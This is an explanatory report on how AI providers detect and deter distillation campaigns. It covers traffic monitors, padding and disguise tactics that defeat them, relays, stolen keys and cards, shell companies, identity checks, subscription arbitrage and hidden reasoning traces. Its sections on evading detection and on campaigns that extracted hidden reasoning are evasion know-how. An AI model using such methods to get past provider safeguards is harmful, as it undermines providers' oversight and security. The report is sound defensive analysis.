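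Operators can weaken this monitor by padding their traffic with ordinary questions alongside the useful ones. In the data Khilar used for development, detection fell from 85% of weeks to between 21% and 24% when half of every account's traffic was padding.

Khilar's remedy, called hollowed selection, ignores the size of each account's deviation. The deviation is like an arrow whose direction depends on the account's topics and whose length depends on how far its questions differ from normal ones. Padding shortens the arrow but barely turns it, so padded accounts still point the same way, and they count as much as any others. The method also ignores how concentrated any single account's questions are, because otherwise one honest user who asks only about chemistry homework could dominate the search.

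### The most distinctive honest group

To be noticed, a campaign has to look more unusual than every group of honest users active that week. Khilar calls this limit the benign-coordination barrier. For a week with A accounts, the barrier B is the lowest score for which

P(highest score of any honest group ≤ B) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the false-alarm rate the provider accepts. The monitor detects a campaign exactly when the campaign's score is above B. The same campaign could therefore be obvious at a provider whose customers have little in common and invisible at one where hundreds of students submit the same problems every week.

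Some honest groups may behave exactly like the campaign. Suppose such a group appears in a given week with probability π, independently of what other users do, and its questions have the same joint distribution as the campaign's. Khilar's law-matching result is that any test with false-alarm rate α then has power (the chance of an alarm in a week that contains the campaign) of at most α/π.

With α = 1% and π = 10%, the power is at most 10%. In 1,000 weeks without a campaign, the provider accepts ten false alarms, and 100 of the weeks contain an honest group that matches the campaign. Even if all ten alarms fall in those 100 weeks, the test flags a matching group only 10% of the time. It can't detect the campaign more often than that, because a week with the campaign looks the same as a week with the honest group.

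This bound holds for any analysis of the questions, but it depends heavily on how common the matching groups are. If they appear in only 1% of weeks, the bound is 100% and rules nothing out. If they are common, the provider must either use evidence other than the questions, such as payments or timing, or accept more false alarms.

A campaign that closely but not exactly resembles honest groups takes longer to detect. The best test that accumulates evidence needs about ln(1/α)/D weeks, where D is the evidence an average week provides, measured as the relative entropy between scores with and without the campaign. With α = 1%, that is about five weeks if D = 1 and 46 weeks if D = 0.1. Some of the reported campaigns lasted less than three weeks, so a long delay in detection can help a distiller as much as never being detected.

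Khilar also worked out which campaign is hardest to detect. It consists of the questions that real users ask, with a somewhat larger share of useful ones. If honest traffic contains a share p of useful questions, a campaign of n questions can hide about

√(2p(1 − p) × n × ln(1/α))

extra useful questions. In Khilar's data, 1.48% of honest questions concerned the relevant kind of mathematics. A campaign of 19,680 questions over twelve weeks could then include about 51 useful questions beyond the 291 that honest traffic of the same size would contain. Doubling the extra number takes four times as many questions. This calculation assumes an ideal monitor that already knows which accounts to watch, so a real campaign could probably hide more.

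### Results on 17 untouched weeks

Khilar developed the monitor on WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations also used in the randomised slowing test. Repeatedly tuning the monitor to the same 24 test weeks could make it look better than it is, so Khilar froze it and ran it once on 17 later weeks not used to design it. In each test, Khilar planted 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 questions a week.

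The table gives the share of weekly tests in which each version raised an alarm because of the campaign. The ranges cover different encoders and population sizes. The multi-group version scores groups from up to 20 shared directions, rather than only the strongest one, and keeps the highest score.

| Planted campaign | Original version | Hollowed selection | Multi-group version |
|---|---|---|---|
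| Mathematics problems from a training dataset | 86–90% | 100% | 97–100% |
| The same, with half the questions ordinary | 0% | 50–96% | 0% |
| Least detectable campaign | 0% | 3–4% | 0% |
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.0–1.8% | 0.3–1.9% | 0–2.5% |

All three versions catch a campaign that splits a dataset across many accounts without disguising it. Only hollowed selection still works against padding. A simpler scan, which counts questions by topic, caught the least detectable campaign in 10% of tests in one setting, but its false-alarm rate was 11.3% in another.

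The 50 planted accounts made up between about 10% and 50% of the accounts in these tests. Khilar found no detector with both an acceptable false-alarm rate and useful power when the share was 2.5% or less. The share at a large provider would probably be much lower, as in the earlier example of 10 million accounts, where it was 0.25%.

The main difficulty is finding the right group. When Khilar gave the scoring step the complete list of planted accounts, they scored above the threshold even when there were only 50 among 10,000. Without the list, the original version had selected other accounts. The multi-group version could find most undisguised campaigns at this scale, but only with thresholds set on the test data, which a provider could not do. With thresholds a provider could use, its false-alarm rate was 5% at best.

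Questions are more useful for extending a list of known fake accounts. Khilar started with 30% of a campaign's accounts and added the 50 accounts whose questions deviated in the way most similar to theirs. This recovered 96 to 100% of the campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000, although the program knew the campaign's size in advance. A provider could find the first 30% through shared payment cards and use timing as a separate check on the added accounts.

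Both Khilar's monitor and the test from Liu and colleagues depend on past traffic being free of attacks. When a campaign had grown gradually during the eight weeks before testing, hollowed selection's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%, because the campaign's own activity had raised the threshold. The detection rate for the multi-group version fell from 89% to zero. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, when attack questions made up 5% of the past traffic, the test wrongly flagged 62.7% of honest windows.

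A provider that starts monitoring today cannot assume that its recent logs are clean, because Alibaba's campaign ran for about three months and the joint advisory dates distillation back to 2024. The provider could compare new traffic with an older, trusted set, but honest users' questions gradually move away from that set. When Khilar tried this comparison on the development weeks, detection of a slowly growing campaign rose from 12% to 44%, and false alarms rose to 5.2%.

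### The price of staying undetected

A distiller that adds padding has to pay for questions that teach the student little. *HODA* (2021), which describes another monitor of single accounts, gives the basic formula: if a share s of the questions is padding, the attack costs 1/(1 − s) times as much. The cost therefore doubles if half of the questions are padding.

Khilar tested how much this matters by training the 360-million-parameter student described earlier on the answers that each campaign would have collected. With the total number of questions fixed, making half of them ordinary questions as padding reduced the student's gain in school mathematics by 24% to 48%, because the ordinary questions taught it nothing about the subject.

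Campaigns with more thorough disguises improved the student less. From 3,000 questions, the student gained 10.4 percentage points from the undisguised campaign but only 2.2 from the least detectable one. Khilar also had a small language model rewrite mathematics problems in the style of real users, but a classifier judged only 7.9% of the rewrites to be user-like. Selecting rewrites so that the collection resembled real questions as closely as possible left the equivalent of only about 151 distinct problems. The student gained 4.4 points from that campaign, or 42% of the undisguised campaign's gain, the largest gain from any campaign that evaded every detector.

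Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when the student learned a different task, judging whether a film review is positive. When the attacker chose questions that resembled honest traffic, the student's accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. Detection fell from 84% to between 70% and 78% at an attack share of 5%, but the test still caught every window at a share of 10% or more.

The evidence is too limited to treat the 42% figure as a general ceiling. Khilar worked alone and measured the effect with one very small student model on one benchmark of 400 problems, with two training runs for each result. A gain of 4.4 points is about 18 problems.

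The rewriting model was also small, at 1.5 billion parameters, and a current frontier model could probably imitate users far better. A disguise also does little to reduce the student's gains if the student already has the skill, and Khilar's other small student gained as much from padded campaigns as from undisguised ones.

The traffic is another limitation, because WildChat contains consumer conversations. Khilar also treated each internet address as an account, although several people may share an address and one person may use several. Companies that call a model from software probably send more templated questions than people who chat with it. If so, honest coordination would be stronger at an API provider, and campaigns would be harder to detect. Honest coordination also varies over time, and by one measure it roughly doubled between the development weeks and the 17 later weeks.

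Khilar published all 184 predictions made before the experiments, including the 74 that failed. One failed prediction greatly underestimated how badly slow growth would damage the detectors. This openness makes the study more credible, but nobody else has yet repeated it on a provider's own logs.

### Honest benchmarks and relayed questions

A customer who runs a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, can look exactly like a distiller. Khilar simulated honest groups that split a school mathematics benchmark among several accounts. On the 17 later weeks, the original monitor falsely flagged the ten-account group in 87% of tests and the three-account group in 88%. Hollowed selection flagged the ten-account group in every test and the three-account group in 34%.

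Khilar designed the score to recognise machine-generated training data, which covers a topic without much repetition, but the score responds to any coordinated group that asks about a topic rare in ordinary traffic. During development, the monitor caught campaigns of human-written problems in 94% of weeks and campaigns of generated problems in 79%. A benchmark of mixed subjects set off the alarm only 2 to 7% of the time, but a company that tests a model for one particular job has good reason to use a narrow benchmark, which could set off the alarm more often.

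A reviewer cannot settle these cases from the questions alone, because the customer could use the same answers to test the model or to train another one. The reviewer would have to ask the customer or look at other evidence, such as the number of questions. A company testing a model usually has little reason to send hundreds of thousands of questions to the same version, while a distiller benefits from every new answer.

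Unlike a benchmark, which is unusual but innocent, a relay may send ordinary questions while a rival laboratory keeps the answers for training. Real users are present every week, so if the relay's traffic has exactly the same distribution as theirs, π is 100% and the law-matching bound equals the false-alarm rate. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would then catch the relay in at most 1% of weeks.

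A laboratory that relays its own customers' questions also doesn't need to disguise them. Khilar's covert campaigns were limited by the supply of questions that were both useful and natural, but customers provide an almost unlimited supply.

Relayed traffic may not exactly match normal traffic. If several customers' conversations pass through one account, the account may switch between topics more than one person would. DeepSeek selected customers who used coding tools, so its relayed traffic probably contained an unusually large share of programming. But a provider that already serves many programmers might not notice, and a transfer station that gives each customer a separate account would avoid the unusual topic switching. Khilar did not simulate relays, so it remains unknown how easy they are to detect.

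Alibaba's campaign, at the other extreme, added one fixed prompt to every request. Khilar's monitor detected simulated campaigns that used a fixed template in 94% of weeks, and searching for identical text would be even simpler.

### Scoring a detector with unreliable labels

Measuring a detector's accuracy requires knowing which accounts were malicious, and providers rarely know this. In *Inference-Layer Security*, Lee (2026) examined how this missing information affects a detector's apparent accuracy by simulating an AI service in which the malicious accounts are known.

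The simulation includes distillation and other abuses, such as stolen keys and attempts to bypass safeguards. It divides each account's activity into sessions. Many features of a distiller's session, including the number of requests, overlap with those of a heavy but honest user, but others differ, such as how regularly the requests arrive and how varied the questions are.

Lee trained one detector and scored it against three sets of labels, mainly using AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. The detector ranks sessions from most to least suspicious, and AUPRC is roughly the average of the precision at each malicious session's rank. Suppose two of ten sessions are malicious and the detector ranks them first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the fourth, so the average is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of sessions that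 are malicious.

| Labels used for scoring | Sessions labelled malicious | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 3.22% | 0.993 |
| Labels confirmed by investigators | 0.70% | 0.609 |
| Labels a safety team would normally have | 1.47% | 0.313 |

The detector and its ranking are the same in all three rows. In the example with ten sessions, suppose nobody investigated the session ranked first, so the records list it as honest. The only session labelled malicious is now the one ranked fourth, and the score drops from 0.75 to 0.25, although the detector was right about both sessions.

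Labels are especially scarce for distillation. Lee assumed that a safety team eventually labels only 10% of distillation sessions, after a median delay of 90 days. The ordinary labels also include false positives, such as honest customers whom the service suspended. A detector that correctly ranks those customers low gets a worse score, because the evaluation counts them as abusers it missed.

Lee chose these rates by judgement, so the size of the gap depends on those assumptions. The simulated distillers also behaved quite regularly, and their campaigns used about 12 accounts on average, compared with the thousands in Anthropic's reports, so the score of 0.993 doesn't show that real distillation is easy to detect. The experiment does show that poor records could lead a provider to discard a good detector.

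Poor records can also make a detector look better than it is. If a provider's labels come mostly from campaigns that an older detector caught, a new detector that catches the same campaigns will score well even if it also misses the ones the older detector missed.

Even with good labels, the provider has to choose its thresholds carefully. Lee's detector ranked distillation sessions well, with an AUPRC of 0.79 against the true labels. But when it assigned each session to the most probable category, it almost never chose distillation, because honest sessions were much more common. Setting a separate threshold for each type of abuse and a stricter standard for calling a session honest improved the results across the categories.

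A provider could get some reliable labels by running test extraction campaigns against its own service, much as Khilar planted accounts in old logs. It would then know which accounts its detector should have flagged and how many answers each one collected before being flagged. These tests would measure recall only for the extraction methods the provider thought to imitate.

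## Making fake accounts expensive

No published detector finds every fake account, but a provider may not need one that does, because a distiller has reason to stop if the answers cost more than they are worth. Providers can raise that cost by increasing the price of an identity, which is the minimum an operator must spend to get one more account that the provider treats as an independent customer.

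This price includes failed attempts, but only a share of anything the operator can reuse. A $50 identity document that supports ten accounts adds $5 to the price of each. If the provider accepts each document only once, the document adds the full $50.

### The cost of an exchange

A distiller's average cost is

cost per exchange = t + a/q,

where t is the price paid for the exchange itself, a is the cost of an account and q is the number of exchanges the account completes before the provider bans it. In Anthropic's February 2026 figures, about 24,000 accounts produced 16 million exchanges, so q was about 667 on average.

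Anthropic did not report what those accounts cost. The table shows what the accounts would add to the cost of collecting 16 million exchanges, assuming $5 for an ordinary account and another $200 if it also needs a real person's identity. The $5 figure is based on phone-verified Google accounts, for which sellers have asked up to $4.50.

| Cost of an account | Exchanges before a ban | Accounts needed | Added cost per exchange | Added cost of the campaign |
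|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 667 | 24,000 | 0.75 cents | $120,000 |
| $5 | 20 | 800,000 | 25 cents | $4 million |
| $205 | 667 | 24,000 | 31 cents | $4.9 million |
| $205 | 20 | 800,000 | $10.25 | $164 million |

Higher account prices and faster bans multiply each other's effect on the added cost of extraction. If accounts cost 41 times as much and are banned after 1/33 as many exchanges, that added cost rises almost 1,400-fold.

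Banning an account after 20 exchanges is hard, however. An account used as heavily as Alibaba's, at about 850 exchanges a day, reaches 20 in 34 minutes, but Anthropic's bans often take up to two hours. To keep q at 20, the provider would have to ban faster or limit how many requests a new account can send.

### What the answers are worth

Suppose the model costs $25 per million output tokens and a typical answer has 2,000 tokens. Ignoring the smaller charge for the question, t is 5 cents, and 16 million answers cost $800,000. Accounts at $5 each add only 15% to that. In the last row of the table, the accounts cost about 200 times as much as the answers.

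Whether $164 million would stop a laboratory depends on how much it would cost to develop the same skills another way. The sum is about 29 times the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as the training cost of V3, which excludes earlier research and experiments. American frontier laboratories invest billions in training compute, according to Just Security, an online publication on law and security. A laboratory with that budget could afford $164 million, although it would be a very large sum for one set of training data.

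The distiller can also compare the price of an answer with the cost of hiring a person to write one. If a programmer who earns $50 an hour needs an hour to write a worked solution, an answer at just over $10 is still much cheaper. But the programmer can solve an easy problem in five minutes for about $4, which is less than the price of the answer.

A high price is also less effective against small campaigns, because the first examples usually improve a student model the most. In Khilar's experiment with a very small student, the first 1,000 question-and-answer pairs raised its mathematics score by 7.5 points, and the last 7,000 of 10,000 pairs added only 5.5. At $10.25 per pair, the early gains would have cost about $1,400 a point and the later ones about $13,000 a point. At that price, a distiller might stop after the first few thousand answers and still get much of the benefit.

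Distillers can also switch to another provider. Zhipu first tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Anthropic's Fable, then gave up and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu's employees switched expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. A distiller would presumably react the same way to a price difference, so a provider that raises its prices may mostly move extraction to its competitors.

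The formula needs another term for transfer stations, because their ordinary customers pay them. If a station earns r per exchange, the net cost of each saved exchange is t + a/q − r. This can be negative, so a laboratory that owns a profitable station makes money while collecting training data. More expensive accounts would stop this kind of extraction only if they also made reselling unprofitable.

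### Market prices for fake accounts

When a service verifies a new user by texting a code, a seller with racks of SIM cards can receive the code and pass it to a customer. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) presents an index of daily prices for these verifications on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

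| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Prices also differ by platform. The worldwide average is 8 cents for Shopify, one of the cheapest, and $1.02 for WhatsApp, one of the most expensive.

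These prices are for a single text message, and the published averages don't include an AI provider. They still suggest that a phone check alone does little. At the American price, it adds 0.04 cents per exchange if an account lasts 667 exchanges, and 1.3 cents if it lasts 20.

The advertised price of a phone number can understate the cost of verifying an account, because some numbers fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If a seller charged 26 cents per attempt, including failures, each success would cost $1.24 at the first rate and 29 cents at the second. Much of the difference comes from virtual numbers, which many platforms block because they often carry data that identifies them as virtual. Numbers on physical SIM cards are much harder to distinguish from those of ordinary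 customers.

An AI provider can refuse a phone number it has seen before, but it cannot stop the seller from using the same SIM card elsewhere. Anton Dek, who co-led the study, says one card can serve hundreds of platforms. Sellers recover its cost through popular services such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from all the others. A distiller therefore pays only a small part of the card's price.

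Heavy demand could push prices up. In the month before national elections, verification prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. A campaign that needed 800,000 accounts might itself raise the price it pays, though increases of this size would hardly matter at 26 cents each.

### What earlier platforms learned

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, were an early attempt to make accounts expensive. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, argued for judging them by comparing the market price of a solution with the value of what the puzzle protects. Low-paid workers solved them for about $1 per thousand, and one service charged only for correct solutions, as Krebs on Security (2010) reported.

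By this standard, a CAPTCHA is nearly useless against distillation. Requiring one for every exchange would add only a tenth of a cent to the cost of each exchange. It would also block honest API customers, because their requests come from software.

In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) tracked 27 merchants of fake Twitter accounts for ten months. A typical price was $40 per thousand accounts, or 4 cents each, according to a summary of the study by the RCMP, Canada's federal police. In the months they were active, the merchants registered 10 to 20% of all the accounts that Twitter later flagged for spam, and together they earned between $127,000 and $459,000.

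The researchers bought 121,027 of these accounts and used what they learned to identify several million more. Twitter then disabled 95% of those. An AI provider could try something similar by buying access from a transfer station, sending it a distinctive request and checking which account the request arrives through. Each purchase would expose an account in the station's pool, and the provider could use that account as a starting point for the timing methods that rank the rest.

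Phone verification raised the price of fake accounts at first. In a 2014 set of slides, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues put phone-verified accounts at 10 to 100 times the price of others. Yahoo accounts cost $8 per thousand at the time, and access to between 15,000 and 30,000 network addresses cost $250 a month. An operator could therefore give every account its own address for at most 1.7 cents a month each.

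Sellers soon found cheaper phone numbers. In *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, the published version of the study, Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy (2014) examined 4,695 accounts they had bought and a random sample of 300,000 others from Google. Sellers were using free internet phone numbers and short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia. Account prices fell by 30 to 40% and stayed down until Google penalised verifications from the carriers that sellers abused most. A provider that introduces a check and doesn't update it can expect the price of its fake accounts to fall in the same way.

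### Payment cards and stolen keys

A card check takes most honest customers a minute, though it excludes people without a suitable card. Operators of fake accounts pass the check with stolen cards or with virtual cards, which are hard to ban because honest businesses use them too.

A stolen card lets the distiller avoid the cost of the exchanges as well as the cost of the check. The cardholder pays for the exchanges, or the provider does once the cardholder disputes the charge, so t falls to roughly zero for the distiller. The only remaining expense is the price of the card and the other parts of the account, divided by q. A cardholder may not notice a charge for days, so the provider cannot wait for complaints if it wants to keep q low.

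A distiller who uses a stolen API key avoids the sign-up checks. In a criminal case unrelated to distillation, Anthropic found that attackers had used one stolen key for about three weeks. At Alibaba's rate of 850 exchanges a day, a distiller could have collected nearly 18,000 answers in that time. If the key had cost $200, the distiller would have paid about 1 cent per answer and nothing for the tokens.

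Spending limits and alerts on each key would help, because they shorten the time before someone notices misuse. But the limits might also stop an honest customer's service just when it becomes popular. Stricter checks on new accounts may make stolen keys more attractive to attackers.

### Deposits and usage tiers

A provider can require customers to pay in advance. Honest customers eventually spend the whole deposit on usage, but a distiller loses whatever remains when the provider bans the account.

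With a $50 deposit and a price of 5 cents per exchange, an account banned after 20 exchanges has used $1 and loses the other $49, which adds $2.45 to the cost of each exchange. An account banned after 667 exchanges has used about $33, so losing the remaining $17 adds only about 2.5 cents to each. The deposit therefore hurts a distiller mainly if bans are quick. It is useless against a distiller who pays with a stolen card. Wrongly banned customers also lose their money unless the provider has a reliable appeals process.

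Usage tiers let an account send more requests as it gets older and pays more. They keep q down by limiting what an account can collect before the provider can judge it. If new accounts could send only 100 requests on their first day, a provider that took a full day to ban a fake one would give it at most 100 answers. But an honest programmer with a new account, whose coding agent makes hundreds of requests a day, would have to wait or ask for an exception.

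Operators can open accounts early and leave them to age, or buy established ones. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a shop that offers Google Ads accounts with a high trust rating for between £5 and €300. These are advertising accounts, but they show that sellers can charge for the trust an account has built up. Operators who age their own accounts have to pay for them weeks before they can use them, and may lose them in the meantime.

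### Proof of work

A provider can require computation from users instead of money. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic and colleagues (2022) propose that users solve a puzzle before they can read each answer. A hash function scrambles the request together with a number, and the user's computer has to find a number that makes the result start with a certain number of binary zeros. The only way to find it is trial and error, and each extra zero doubles the expected number of attempts. The provider can check the solution with a single calculation.

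The puzzles get harder as a user's requests reveal more about the model. To estimate how much a request reveals, the provider trains several models on separate parts of its training data and compares their answers. If the models disagree, the answer depends more on particular training data and so reveals more. In tests on image classifiers, the puzzles made extraction take up to 100 times as much work, while ordinary users needed at most about twice as long.

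The method would be hard to transfer to a frontier language model. Training several such models just to set puzzle difficulty would be extremely expensive. Distillers who relay ordinary customers' questions would also get the same easy puzzles as everyone else. If the difficulty depended on how much an operator had already learned through one account, the operator could start again with a new one.

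Computing power is also much cheaper for a laboratory than for an ordinary user. If a processor core rents for 5 cents an hour, a puzzle that adds 5 cents to the cost of a request has to occupy one core for an hour. A laptop with eight cores would need seven and a half minutes per request, so a coding agent that made 300 requests would spend more than 37 hours on puzzles. Douceur's result about unequal resources applies here, because any puzzle that a customer's laptop can solve in a reasonable time costs little for a company with a data centre. A provider that already bills its customers could instead add the 5 cents to its price and receive the money itself.

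### Identity documents

Identity checks can raise the price of an account much further, particularly if each person can verify only one. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, some features and models require a government photo ID and possibly a selfie, and a person can verify only one account or organisation. Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models* describes an earlier, looser rule that let one ID verify a new organisation every 90 days. If a rented identity cost $200, it could support about four organisations a year under that rule, at $50 each, but only one under the current rule.

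Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company verifies identity in a few cases, including for access to certain capabilities and during routine integrity checks. Individuals need a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic also requires verification when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. OpenAI, by contrast, lets customers who are not approved keep their existing access, so its check protects only particular models and features.

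Google has relied more on payment history. In 2025, anyone with a Google account could use the Gemini API for free at low limits, and paid use required a billing account. The second paid tier required more than $250 in spending and a payment made at least 30 days earlier. Google may have changed these thresholds since, but a rule like this makes a distiller spend money and wait, without requiring proof of identity.

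For honest customers, the main drawback of identity checks is the loss of privacy. Persona, which carries out Anthropic's checks, holds the images of customers' documents and faces. Some people don't have an acceptable document, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI accepts digital IDs. Some OpenAI customers have refused to give biometric data to an outside company.

Asking only suspicious accounts for identification reduces this burden and makes a detector's mistakes less harmful. In the earlier example of 10 million accounts, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% per account flagged 22,500 fake accounts and 99,750 honest ones. Suppose the provider asks all the flagged accounts for identification, and 90% of the honest customers but only 10% of the fake accounts pass. The provider would then ban 20,250 fake accounts, but it would still ban 9,975 honest ones. That makes 67% of its bans correct,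 compared with 18% if it had banned every flagged account.

The result depends on how many fake accounts can pass the identity check. An operator can pay someone to show a genuine document, take the selfie and hand over the account. DomainTools found a wholesaler of TikTok accounts that had already passed China's real-name checks. Nobody has published a reliable price for a rented identity at an AI provider, so the $200 in the table is an assumption. If a rented identity cost $20, accounts banned after 20 exchanges would add $1.25 to the cost of each exchange instead of $10.25.

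A provider could ask for another selfie at random times, which would force the operator to keep the real person available. This would suit chat accounts better than API keys, since an honest company's software also runs when nobody is there to take a selfie.

Large campaigns might have trouble finding enough people. At 20 exchanges per account and one account per person, 16 million exchanges would require 800,000 people, and recruiting them would be slow and hard to hide. At 667 exchanges per account, the operator would need only 24,000 people.

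### Company checks and shell companies

Businesses can verify through their official records. OpenAI may ask for a company's legal name, address, tax or registration number and documents, and evidence that the person applying is authorised to do so, and may screen the company for legal and other risks. Anthropic asks organisations for their name, address and registration number, and for a photo ID from the person applying. These checks take longer than a selfie and are hardest for new businesses, which have few records to show.

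A shell company can pass a registration check because its registration is real. MiniMax, for instance, ran its transfer station through a company with no visible connection to MiniMax. To detect this, the provider would have to find out who owns and funds the company, which the registration number alone may not reveal.

Verification can even make extraction cheaper. Suppose that setting up a shell company and getting it verified costs $5,000. If the provider then trusts the company enough to allow it a million exchanges, the account adds only half a cent to the cost of each one. A $5 account that lasts for 667 exchanges adds about three-quarters of a cent. The stricter check raises the cost of an account, a, but the added trust raises the number of exchanges per account, q, by a larger factor. A provider would have to keep watching verified companies and raise their limits slowly.

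The same applies to discounts and special programmes. In February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because operators exploited these routes most often. Such programmes often offer free or discounted usage, which also lowers t.

### Personhood credentials

An identity check reveals who a customer is, but to limit fake accounts, a provider only needs to know whether the same person already has an account. In *Personhood Credentials*, Adler and colleagues (2024) propose a way to check this without identifying the customer. A trusted issuer, such as a government, checks that somebody is a real person and gives them one digital credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing their name.

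Software combines a secret in the credential with the website's name to create a pseudonym. A person always gets the same pseudonym on a given site, so a provider can refuse a second account or keep a banned person out. The person gets a different pseudonym on another site, and the two sites cannot link the pseudonyms even if they compare records.

This would provide much of what Douceur's ideal authority requires, and people would give up less privacy than by sending a passport to every service. The protection is weaker if there are several issuers, since a person may get a credential from each. An issuer that cooperates with a distiller could also create credentials for people who don't exist.

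People could still rent out their credentials or have them stolen. Adler and colleagues discuss safeguards such as expiry dates and repeated checks that the rightful holder is present, but these make the system less convenient. The credential also proves only that someone is a person, not which country they are in, whom they work for or what they will do with the answers.

Personhood credentials are harder to apply to API customers because many of them are companies. A company might need dozens of keys, and would have to tie them to its employees' credentials or go through a separate business check. If the business check were easier to pass, distillers would use that instead. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published checks currently ask for a personhood credential.

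### Flat-rate subscriptions

All these checks raise a, but a distiller can also save money by lowering t. API customers usually pay for each token, while subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee and can use the model up to some limit. Providers can offer this because many subscribers use much less than the limit, but a distiller uses as much as possible.

Suppose a subscription costs $200 a month and allows 850 exchanges a day. Over 30 days, the distiller gets 25,500 exchanges at about 0.8 cents each. At the API price of 5 cents each, they would cost $1,275. Buying flat-rate access to avoid the higher price per token is called subscription arbitrage.

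This is probably why the companies in the joint advisory bought premium subscriptions in bulk. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that StepFun pooled its employees' accounts and automatically spread sessions across them. The agencies also describe companies that chose between subscriptions, APIs and other routes by price, so closing one cheap route would shift their traffic to the next cheapest.

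Early bans remove the advantage, because the distiller has already paid for the whole month. In this example, the subscription becomes cheaper than the API only after 4,000 exchanges, or nearly five days at full use. If the provider bans the account after 20 exchanges and doesn't refund the fee, each exchange has cost $10, even if the distiller paid nothing for the account beyond the subscription.

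The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching the ratio of usage to subscription price. In the example, the subscriber uses $1,275 worth of the model for $200, a ratio of about 6.4. A distiller can avoid attention by using each subscription less, but then each exchange costs more. If the provider investigates every account above a ratio of 2, a distiller who stays below it pays at least 2.5 cents per exchange instead of 0.8, even if the rule never catches anyone.

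A high ratio identifies unprofitable customers, many of whom are honest. Paganini (2026), in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, lists further signs from the advisory, such as around-the-clock use and new accounts that reach their maximum immediately. He warns that companies whose employees share accounts could trigger false alarms. A programmer who leaves a coding agent running overnight could too.

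A provider can also end the arbitrage by turning every subscription into an allowance that customers spend at API prices, as some coding services now do. But heavy users then lose the same discount that made the subscription attractive to distillers. TokenPlans' *The allowance wall* (2026) collects anecdotal complaints from these services' users on online forums, including one from a subscriber to a $200 plan who said that one small task had used about 21% of the month's allowance.

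## Withholding and altering the answers

A provider that can't tell a distiller's accounts from its customers' accounts can still limit how much any account can extract. If each exchange teaches a rival's student model less, the rival gains less by opening more accounts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller obtains and how much computing power is available for training.

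Providers can block requests that look like extraction attempts, hide or summarise reasoning traces, or change the answers so that a model trained on them learns less. Anthropic and OpenAI already block such requests and summarise traces. Most methods for changing the answers come from academic papers and were tested on open models.

### What summaries keep from a distiller

In the Anthropic tests described earlier, students scored 80.4% after training on full reasoning traces and 71.8% after training on summaries. 新智元 reports that OpenAI ran a similar test, training one copy of a model on a teacher's exact traces and another on the summaries and final answers that users see. The copy trained on exact traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity benchmarks. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O’Shei (2026) adds that this advantage remained after a light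 round of reinforcement learning.

A student model still learns something from summaries, and how much depends on its ability before training. If Anthropic's student had started at 60%, full traces would have added 20.4 points, and providing only summaries would have cut that gain by 8.6 points, or 42%. If it had started at 70%, providing only summaries would have cut the gain by 83%. A distiller might also recover part of the lost gain by using Trace Inversion, the method mentioned earlier, to generate substitute traces.

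Hiding traces also hurts honest customers. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to supervise agents. A trace often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong, even though it is not always a reliable account of what the model is doing. A customer who sees only a summary may notice the problem later, perhaps after the agent has deleted something.

### How providers protect hidden traces

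Hiding a model's reasoning trace achieves little if users can get the model to repeat it. The campaigns against Claude and OpenAI's models relied on getting the models to do this, and in 2026 outside researchers recovered hidden reasoning from several providers' models.

In September 2026, OpenAI described the July campaign and said it was strengthening its defences. Two months later, its *Combatting adversarial distillation* set out an approach that combines model training, checks on individual requests and responses, and action against whole campaigns.

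Some of these checks protect the model's hidden reasoning in long conversations. A model that works over many steps needs its earlier reasoning, so the provider has to give it that reasoning without showing it to the user. According to O'Shei, OpenAI's API now ties the reasoning to the messages before it. If someone edits one of those messages, the API drops the reasoning that followed. Classifiers also check the text that the model sends to outside tools, because that text could reveal the reasoning.

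Anthropic introduced a similar restriction, called preserved thinking, with Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. 许 reports that API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the history of a conversation with these models. Older Claude models cannot read the newer models' traces, so a distiller cannot use a less protected model to reveal them. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the trace, which stops an operator from collecting traces through one account and unlocking them through another.

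The editing rule applies only to newer accounts, so it probably makes older ones more valuable to distillers. An operator who opened accounts before September could save them for extracting reasoning.

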